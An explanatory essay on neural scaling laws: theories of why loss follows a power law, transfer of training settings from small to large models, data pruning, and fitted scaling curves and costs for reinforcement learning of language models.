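Algorithms and scale also can't be fully separated. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from a factor of about 8 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Extending the curves to 2023 compute levels gives the factor of several hundred that dominates their account of progress. This is a very long extrapolation from small models, but if it is right, much of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from using the same invention with more compute, and a developer who had never scaled up would have seen little of that progress.

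*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T; beyond that point, further gains require more compute. But the essay also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the field was heading toward large scale. Without the laws, or the earlier bets on size, some of these researchers might have spent those years looking for methods that work well in small models, and nobody knows how much they would have found.

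## Does a theory of why loss follows a power law help builders more than a fitted curve?

No theory has yet been more useful to developers than a fitted curve for choosing a model's size. Theory has helped more with training settings such as the learning rate, and it has suggested a way for models to learn more from each training example. A good explanation of the power law could also help developers predict where the curve will end and work out what would make it steeper, which a fit cannot do.

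### The dimension of the data

Three months after OpenAI's study, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an explanation in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They argued that the power law's exponent depends on how many independent ways the data can vary.

A small photograph contains thousands of numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, and a network needs to track only the ones that matter for its task. The number of ways that matter is the intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and uses a simple approximation in each. A larger network can divide the space into more, smaller regions.

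If the number of regions is N and each has width s, then N = s^(−d), so halving the width takes 2^d times as many parameters. A straight-line approximation within a region has an error proportional to s². The reducible loss grows with the square of a small error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The formula accounts for both slow returns and long, smooth curves. With d = 53, halving the width of the regions would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, so a model a thousand times larger divides the space only slightly more finely.

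Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training small networks to imitate random ones with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighboring points inside the trained networks, and found it was close to 4/α. The formula also held for simple image classifiers. It was less accurate for language, where OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured 90 or more in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They pointed out that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because data with a simple structure are easier to learn than their dimension suggests.

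A builder could in principle use this theory to predict an exponent from a single trained model. For language, a dimension of 90 gives an exponent of 0.044. Halving the loss would then take about 6 million times as many parameters, compared with about 9,000 times at the exponent OpenAI measured. The mismatch has since grown. Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula, which includes an irreducible loss, gives a parameter exponent of about 0.35, which corresponds to a dimension of only 11 or 12.

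*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data, D, and added a case in which the data's dimension doesn't matter. When a small model already has plenty of text, its size sets a floor on its loss, and the small gap above that floor comes from chance, such as which examples happened to be in the training set. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D, an exponent of 1 whatever the data or the model's design. Bahri and colleagues call this "variance-limited" scaling, and they call the slower improvement from dividing the space more finely "resolution-limited".

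*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both kinds of scaling occur together. Loss falls with a small exponent as the scarce resource grows, and approaches a floor with an exponent of 1 as the plentiful one grows. A builder who sees a steep fall toward a floor is therefore increasing the wrong resource. But a fitted formula for L(N, D) already shows where the loss levels off.

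Bahri and colleagues also found that merging image categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while switching to different images or adding noise changed it a lot. That could help someone choose data, but the finding comes from experiments, and the theory doesn't give the size of the change.

### Models simple enough to solve

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) replaces the neural network with a model that can be solved exactly. The artificial data is generated from many hidden features whose strength falls as a power law, so a few features account for most of the variation and each of the rest accounts for little. The model passes this data through a fixed random transformation and then fits a linear formula to the result.

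This model's loss falls as a power law in both parameters and data, and levels off when there is too little of either. With suitable safeguards against memorization, the best plan is to increase both at the same rate, because each new example gives information about one more hidden feature, and the model needs one more parameter to store it.

The power law breaks down once the number of parameters or examples exceeds the number of hidden features. A curve fitted to runs below that point would not predict the breakdown, so a theory could be very useful to someone planning a very large run. To use it, a builder would need to know how many hidden features real text has. Maloney and colleagues could set this number in their artificial data, but they left measuring it in natural data as an open problem.

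Paquette, Xiao and colleagues added a limit on compute to a similar model in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). Over much of the range of data they considered, the best model size grows as C^0.5, whatever the exact properties of the data. They presented this as theoretical confirmation of DeepMind's rule, published two years earlier.

They applied two of DeepMind's methods to their own model, where the true exponent was 0.5, and got 0.508 and 0.525, so the methods work reasonably well on a problem with a known answer. They also found that the measured exponent can take extremely long to settle, especially near a boundary between two kinds of behavior. A curve can therefore look straight across the small runs while its slope is still slowly changing.

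In some cases that theorists have solved, random noise in the training algorithm limits progress, so a different algorithm could change the compute-optimal curve. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) cites several proofs that algorithms designed for this kind of data achieve better exponents. The proofs concern simplified models, but they give researchers something specific to try, which a fitted exponent does not.

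### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the skill at place k in the list is the one needed for a share p of all predictions, where

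p = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

and ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If a skill lowers the penalty from b to a on the predictions that need it, a model with the first n skills has a loss of about

L = a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(1+α))

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in six Pythia models, which gives a ζ of about 12.6. The table assumes, for illustration, that a skill lowers the penalty from 5 nats to 1 and that a network needs 100 examples to learn it.

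| Skills learned | How often the last one is needed | Tokens required | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 prediction in 22,000 | 2.2 million | 3.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 27 million | 2.78 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 330 million | 2.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 40 million | 4.0 billion | 2.21 |

Every row has ten times as many skills as the row above, but the new skills are so rarely useful that the reducible loss falls by only 17 percent. If all skills take up the same number of parameters, learning ten times as many requires a model ten times as large. It also requires about 12 times as much text, because the rarest skills appear less often. For a compute budget C, the best model size would then grow as C^0.48 and the amount of data as C^0.52. This is close to DeepMind's rule, though again the theory came after the experiments.

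To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle suddenly, at different points, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped the tokens for which training would adjust the same parameters. The theory predicts that group sizes fall off with an exponent of 1.08. The researchers measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, a range that also includes 1.35, which would correspond to Epoch AI's value for model size. The test therefore can't distinguish between two scaling exponents that differ by a factor of four, and a developer could not use it to plan a budget.

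The theory also seems to predict the wrong exponent for data. It predicts α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), co-written by Michaud, acknowledges that the skills model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of all at once.

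If the theory is right, a developer could forecast when a model will gain a skill by estimating how often that skill helps to predict the training text. A curve of average loss contains no information about individual skills. But the method for finding skills took so much computation that Michaud and colleagues used it only on a model with 19 million parameters.

### Too many concepts for the space

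*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces the power law to overlap between a model's internal representations. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A typical width is at most a few thousand, while the vocabulary alone has more than 50,000 tokens. A space of m dimensions can have only m directions at right angles to one another, so the model has to let its representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap makes the model partly confuse one token or concept with another.

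When many more than m directions are spread as evenly as possible through a space of m dimensions, the square of the overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. Liu and colleagues found that the loss of a small artificial model fell at the same rate as m grew, across a wide range of assumptions about how often each concept occurs. When they discouraged overlap, the model stored only the most common concepts, and the loss followed a power law only if the concepts' frequencies did, as in the skills theory.

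They then compared models from four open families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. The same calculation for DeepMind's models gave 0.88. The skills and dimension theories have not matched real language models this closely.

The theory also explains why widening a model to reduce loss takes so many parameters. At these exponents, doubling the width removes a little under half of that part of the loss but takes about 5.7 times as many parameters, because wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers encourage overlap instead, and that weight decay, a common setting that pushes parameters toward zero, may work against it. They cite nGPT, a design that keeps its internal representations at a fixed length and trains faster.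 Its success is consistent with their advice, but its designers did not need the theory to develop it.

Liu and colleagues don't know how the loss depends on depth, so they can't derive the best ratio of width to depth or the exponent for parameters. They also didn't study the amount of data. A builder would still have to fit a curve to decide how to use a compute budget.

### Settings that carry over from small models

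Theory has most clearly helped builders choose training settings. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduces a way to find good settings for a large model by tuning a small one. The method builds on a mathematical study of networks as their width approaches infinity and does not depend on any explanation of the power law.

The method corrects a fault in the usual way of setting up a network, which makes the output of wider networks change more at the same learning rate. In a network with one input, a hidden layer of n units and one output, the output is a sum of n products, each of an input parameter and an output parameter. The parameters start out random, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and developers choose the parameters' initial size to keep the sum steady as n grows. The first update adds to each output parameter an amount proportional to the matching input parameter. This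 adds the square of each input parameter, times a shared constant, to the sum. The squares are all positive and cannot cancel, so the change in the output is proportional to n, and is 32 times as large in a network 32 times as wide.

Maximal update parametrization solves the problem by giving different layers their own rules for how initial values and learning rates should change with width, so that every layer changes at a similar speed in a narrow network and a wide one. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would not work, because some layers, including the word embeddings, would then hardly learn. A developer applies the rules to the large model, tunes a small version of it and copies the settings to the large model.

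In an image classifier with the usual setup, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With the new rules, it stayed the same. The researchers then tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the large run. The large model had a loss of 1.98 nats, against 2.03 for a model trained with OpenAI's original settings, and did about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model, which had taken about twice the training compute.

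That comparison probably overstates the gain. The model with the original settings also tracked token positions differently, by mistake, and the researchers trained the new model at higher numerical precision because it kept failing at lower precision. The new model also did worse on LAMBADA when given a few examples. An experiment with BERT, an older language model from Google, gives some further support. The researchers tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to improve the loss of a model with 350 million from 1.731 to 1.683. When they copied the settings without the new rules, training failed completely.

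The method doesn't carry over settings that prevent memorization, such as weight decay, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The mathematics covers changes in width, but only experiments support transfer to greater depth, larger batches and longer training. The small model must also have a width of at least about 256. The method works partly because the best settings stop changing at a fairly small width, even though the loss keeps improving. *Tensor Programs V* describes this as a puzzle that no theory explains.

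A developer can also fit a curve to the best learning rates of small models, but the curve's predictions can be far off, as OpenEuroLLM's were. Maximal update parametrization replaces part of that fit with a calculation. It may make scaling laws more reliable too, since badly tuned small models were one reason the 2020 study got its exponent wrong.

### Choosing examples to beat the curve

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, used theory to look for a way around the power law. They studied a perceptron, a simple network that learns a straight boundary between two classes. With D randomly chosen examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/D. Additional examples help less and less because most of them lie far from the boundary, where the network already gives the right answer.

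If a developer ranks the examples by difficulty and keeps only those nearest the boundary, the network keeps learning something from each one. The error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each equal addition of data removes the same proportion of the remaining error. This works only if the developer discards a larger share as the collection grows. If the share stays fixed, the error soon follows the power law again.

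The theory also predicts that a developer with little data should keep the easiest examples, because a network has to learn the general pattern before it can benefit from exceptions. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this prediction with an image classifier. Earlier researchers had missed it, so in this case the theory led to a useful result before practice did.

In experiments on three collections of images, carefully selecting the training images made error fall faster than the power law predicted over part of the range. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, discarding 20 percent of the training images did not reduce accuracy. The selection method compares each image with typical ones and needs no labels. The saving is useful, but it is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much data, which is far short of exponential returns. Other researchers had already achieved the same reduction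 with a more computationally intensive method.

Exponential returns require heavy pruning and an almost perfect ranking of the examples. In the perceptron, a trial network ranks the examples, and the ranking's accuracy depends on the angle between that network's boundary and the true one. With an error of 10 degrees, a developer with unlimited data gains nothing by keeping less than 24 percent of it, and with 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. Past that limit, the power law applies again. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example separately generally fail when a developer keeps 30 percent of the data or less, and that most of them then do worse than random selection.

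Pruning also doesn't reduce the number of examples a developer must first collect. It saves less compute than it appears to, because networks often did best when they made more passes over the smaller set.

### Has theory caught up?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory but concede that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice". They compare the field to the age of steam, when engineers built working engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. The practical benefits of theory they list so far include using scaling laws to divide compute, transferring settings from small models to large ones, and some training algorithms. But OpenAI and DeepMind found their scaling laws by fitting curves, so the transfer of settings is a much stronger example of theory helping builders.

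For most of the years since 2020, researchers could not agree on why loss follows a power law. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations for resolution-limited scaling alone and described the causes as poorly understood. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still found it unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models. Theory could still become useful to builders despite its late start, as thermodynamics did when it eventually helped engineers build better engines.

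Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) went further in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicting an exponent from measurements of text. They propose that the amount of training data, D, limits how much preceding text a model can learn to use. The connection between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A model can learn from a connection only if it is stronger than the chance patterns in the training text, which shrink as D^(−1/2). The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, for example, doubling this distance would take four times as much text.

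Looking further back makes the next word easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty falls toward its floor as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

L − L∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They measured β from how often pairs of tokens occur together. Without fitting any constant to the loss, they obtained exponents that closely matched those of the models they trained.

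This result would not save a developer much work yet. To measure γ, the researchers had to train language models, because counting every long sequence of words is impossible. They found that one large, well-trained model is enough, but a developer who has already trained several can fit the curve directly. The formula also applies only when data is the limiting resource, so it can't be used to decide how to divide a compute budget. It may be most useful for comparing collections of text, if a developer could measure both exponents for each collection with less compute than training models on that collection would take.

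*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents predicted from language statistics, which it puts at 0.14 to 0.19, describe only the early part of training. Later, as a model becomes confident in its predictions, the loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3. Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much training with an exponent of 1/3, compared with 38 to 140 times as much with the predicted exponents. The published exponent for data in DeepMind's formula, 0.28, is closer to 1/3 than to the predicted range.

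If *Neural Scaling Universality* is right that exponents are fixed, researchers cannot make the curve steeper and should instead study the coefficients that set its height. The paper derives the best ratios of width to depth and of tokens to parameters from those coefficients. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) argues instead that exponents can change with how a network learns and how developers prepare the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions whether the power law comes from the data, and whether the linear models that theorists can solve resemble language models closely enough to settle the matter.

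This disagreement matters to developers because a method that lowers the curve saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while one that makes it steeper saves a larger proportion as scale increases. No theory can yet predict which kind of improvement a new design will bring, so developers still train it at several sizes and fit a curve.

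## Can reinforcement learning be planned from a curve in the same way?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can be planned from a curve only in part. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. A developer can forecast the rest of a stable RL run from its early part and can use fitted curves to compare training methods. But each curve holds for only one starting model, one set of tasks and one method, and the main studies do not show how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL.

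### Why developers turned to RL

Before anyone reported trouble with pretraining, OpenAI already expected RL to scale. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. Those results gave the company confidence that it could scale the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* adds that GPT-4 could already make good use of such reasoning, which motivated the company to train models for it.

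OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 improved steadily with more RL compute, and also when it reasoned for longer before answering. One chart plotted its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, against RL compute on a logarithmic axis. The points lay close to a straight line, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used a later version with labels to work out that accuracy rose from about 33 percent to 66 percent as compute grew about 100-fold.

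Later that autumn, headlines declared scaling dead because companies were getting weaker returns from pretraining. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* took the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 as a sign that increasing model size and data alone was nearing its limits.

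However, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from its pretraining compute, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, which based the comparison on the trend in benchmark scores across eight Llama 3 models. The problem was that RL offered similar gains for much less money.

Chips were also scarce. Another step as large as those between earlier GPT models would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. By You's estimate, this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI instead concentrated on later training of a smaller model, so GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

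Pretraining began to improve again in 2026. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining loss that year mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had predicted something like this in 2025, when he wrote that progress in pretraining would resume once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Developers now have to plan both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

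### What makes RL harder to fit

In a typical method, the model writes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and a program checks the final answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

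The results therefore depend on how hard the problems are for that model. They also depend on what the model has already learned, because it generates its own training material. In pretraining, by contrast, the text does not change as the model improves.

The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can't exceed 100 percent, and it often levels off well below that. Some runs also become unstable. In one common setup, this happened after about 3,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip), once the length limit was cutting off more than 10 percent of the model's attempts. A smooth curve fitted to the first 3,000 hours would not predict this.

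### A curve with a ceiling

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for RL methods that improve predictably. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 updates they had the model attempt each of these 16 times and measured its average pass rate.

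They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises quickly then and does not follow the curve.

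Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They estimated a ceiling of 0.645, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours from the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours. At that point, M / C is 0.218, and raising this to the power 1.70 gives 0.075. The model should therefore have made 1 / 1.075, or 93 percent, of its total gain. The last column below uses an illustrative starting pass rate of 25 percent.

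| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% | 45% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 64% |

Doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours closes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the ceiling but adds only about 2 percentage points. In pretraining, each doubling of compute removes about 12 percent of the reducible loss, according to Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula. A developer who saw this RL curve at 50,000 GPU-hours would have good reason to stop, or to change something that raises the ceiling.

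The second half of the run followed the forecast closely, but the forecast extended only to twice the compute used in the fit. For Llama 3, Meta had extrapolated to about 3,800 times the compute used in its fit. The expected gain was also small, about the size of the method's error. When Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceilings varied enough for them to adopt an error margin of 2 percentage points.

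The run was a better test of whether the curve would flatten. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100 percent when the fit began at 1,500 GPU-hours and 74 percent when it began at 5,000. The sigmoid predicted 64.5 percent both times. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a curve to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours from a run of Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and correctly forecast its progress to 45,000.

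### What raises the ceiling

The most useful result for a developer is that some changes only make training faster, while others change how good the model can become. These are the fitted values for four of the larger runs:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
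| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches both slow the model's early progress. Based on the published constants, if the model starts with a pass rate between 10 and 40 percent, the run with longer attempts overtakes the standard one only after roughly 30,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two after 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Fitting a curve to each run can reveal the higher ceiling early enough to avoid this mistake.

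Numerical precision also had a large effect. The chips that generate the attempts run different software from the chips that update the model, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more digits in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 52 to 61 percent.

Another large gain came from changing how training handles attempts written by a slightly older version of the model. Training has to correct for the difference between the two versions. DAPO, a popular method, can exclude tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. CISPO, the method that Khatri and colleagues preferred, limits the size of the correction but still lets the model learn from those tokens. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards or whether to penalize long answers, mostly affected the speed of training.

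Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and the ceiling stayed within the 2-point margin every time. Even the extra precision, which added 9 points in the early version, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the full recipe, though it still helped Scout. A developer therefore can't forecast how a new recipe will perform by measuring each change separately and adding up the effects.

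The curves also differ between tasks. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics and code together, the steepness was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. They left open how the curve depends on model size, pretraining compute and the amount of RL data. A developer would need to know this to divide a whole training budget.

Khatri and colleagues wanted researchers without huge budgets to identify promising methods from small runs, so they published code for fitting the curves and a recipe that beat their own versions of methods from several AI companies. Any company that wants a stronger model can also use both.

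### How large a model, and how many attempts?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of model size. They used RL to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Instead of a sigmoid, they fitted a power law to the failure rate, L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

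log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

E(N) sets the height of the line for a model with N parameters, and k(N) sets how fast its failure rate falls. Larger models learn faster, but k(N) can never exceed K, and the improvement became small beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more updates.

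Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. That model is only 2.25 times as large as the largest one they fitted, so this too was a short extrapolation. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

This power law has no ceiling, so with enough compute it predicts a pass rate of almost 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues found ceilings far below that. The two results may be compatible. A short stretch in the middle of a sigmoid can look like a power law, and Tan and colleagues say their trend holds while performance is rising rapidly. Their formula is probably safer for comparing models during that rise than for deciding when to stop.

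They also found that a developer with few training problems can reuse them. For a fixed total amount of training, using each problem up to 25 times did no clear harm, but at 100 times the model began to memorize. The gains carried over to other mathematics tests but barely to code or science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A curve for mathematics therefore poorly predicts how much a broader product will improve.

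Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, set out to give developers instructions. They argued that earlier work mostly described how RL scales, while developers need to know how to spend a fixed budget. They measured the budget in attempts:

C = P × n × U

P is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and U is the number of updates to the model. With 32 problems in a batch, for example, a budget of about a million attempts allows 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, but only 64 updates with 512 attempts per problem.

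In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. With a small budget, making few attempts and updating the model often worked better. With a large one, runs with few attempts stopped improving, and more attempts gave better results. On problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, the best number rose to 512, and going up to 2,048 didn't help further. On problems that the starting model almost never solved, the best number leveled off at a lower value.

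More attempts helped on the easier problems mainly by making the model more reliable at what it could already do, and on the harder ones by helping it find rare successes to learn from. Cheng and colleagues also think that more attempts reduce interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes a model worse at another.

Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range. Their general rule held across the three models, but the best number of attempts changed with the model, the difficulty of the problems and even the size of the collection. It fell from 512 to 256 when they trained on 500 problems instead of 6,000. A developer can use the general rule but has to run new experiments to get the specific numbers.

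### A longer test in computer games

The longest extrapolation comes from game-playing programs, not language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks at Google DeepMind to play Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. Much as developers do for pretraining, they used small runs to derive laws for the learning rate and batch size, and IsoFLOP profiles to find the best model size.

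A game's designers decide how many points each achievement earns, so a player's average score can jump or stall even when its skill is improving steadily. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured performance with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. They ran every trained network on the same 1,024 levels and compared the networks in pairs, with the higher score on each level counting as a win. Elo ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute, while average scores were much harder to extrapolate.

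Zheng and colleagues fitted the laws for model size and performance to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations and tested them at 10¹⁸, ten times the largest budget in the fit. The predicted model size was 31 percent too large for Starpilot and 3 percent too large for Craftax, but these errors reduced performance only slightly. In both games, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.44, where C is the compute budget, which is close to DeepMind's rule for language models.

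They then used the laws to plan runs of 10¹⁹ operations, 100 times the largest budget in the fit. Both runs finished about 80 Elo points below the forecast. The laws had predicted the same ratings with a little less than half the compute. Even so, the Craftax network scored 54.0 percent on the game's standard benchmark, against a previous published best of 20.6 percent, though it also trained on about 34 times as much play. So a forecast can be useful for planning even when it is too optimistic. The researchers did not test whether another model size would have done better at this scale.

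The Craftax experiments also revealed a problem that would be hard to predict from a smooth curve. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the networks first learned to fight enemies and then, around the middle budget, learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. In their explanation, replacing one skill with another didn't require more capacity, so the smaller network did better because it saw more of the game for the same compute.

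The researchers left the 10¹⁴ runs out of their Craftax fits because of this reversal. They doubt that one scaling law can hold for every RL environment, since what a network learns next depends on how the game rewards it. They tested only one RL algorithm, and another might behave differently.

### What do the gains cost?

Developers at first used little compute for RL. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for RL on its model R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute it had used for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

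Ord argues that these gains will soon require very large amounts of compute. On OpenAI's charts, raising accuracy on AIME from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute, but only about 100 times as much compute at the time of use. As a check, he looked at a later chart covering both o1 and o3, where accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000 times.

He also estimated how much RL would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times as much pretraining. Earlier research suggested that using 1,000 times as much compute when running the model gives a similar improvement. RL seems to need twice as many factors of ten as that, or about a million times as much RL.

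The cost of scaling up RL depends on how much RL a developer already does. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9 percent. If RL and pretraining use equal amounts, as a chart from xAI suggested for its model Grok 4, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that developers might get another one or two jumps from RL before it became too expensive to scale further.

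Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on thin evidence, mainly the slopes through a few points on OpenAI's charts, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Better methods can also make the curve much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's pass rate rose more than twice as fast as an older method's, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

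The largest ScaleRL run partly supports this reply. Its fitted constants imply that the model went from 10 to 90 percent of its total gain with 13 times as much compute. It was then close to its ceiling, so no amount of further training with the same model, problems and settings would have helped much. Ord's figure describes progress across successive OpenAI models, which may have differed in all three. It is a rough guide to what developers achieved in 2024 and 2025, but weak evidence of what a better method could do.

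The limit on how fast RL compute can grow is more certain than the estimate of how much it will improve scores. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that once RL compute makes up a large part of training, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months and has to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, about fourfold a year. By Ord's rule, a fourfold increase would add about 9 percentage points to a score like o1's on AIME.

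Ord also thought pretraining had stalled, so he worried that developers were losing their ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Pretraining began to improve again in 2026, which weakens that conclusion even if he is right about how much compute RL needs.

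## What do the laws for computation at the time of use tell builders?

Test-time compute is the computation a model does each time someone uses it. Its scaling laws can forecast how often at least one of many attempts at a problem will succeed. They are less useful for deciding which model to train, because the best choice depends on how much people will use the model, what the hardware costs and whether there is a way to check the answers.

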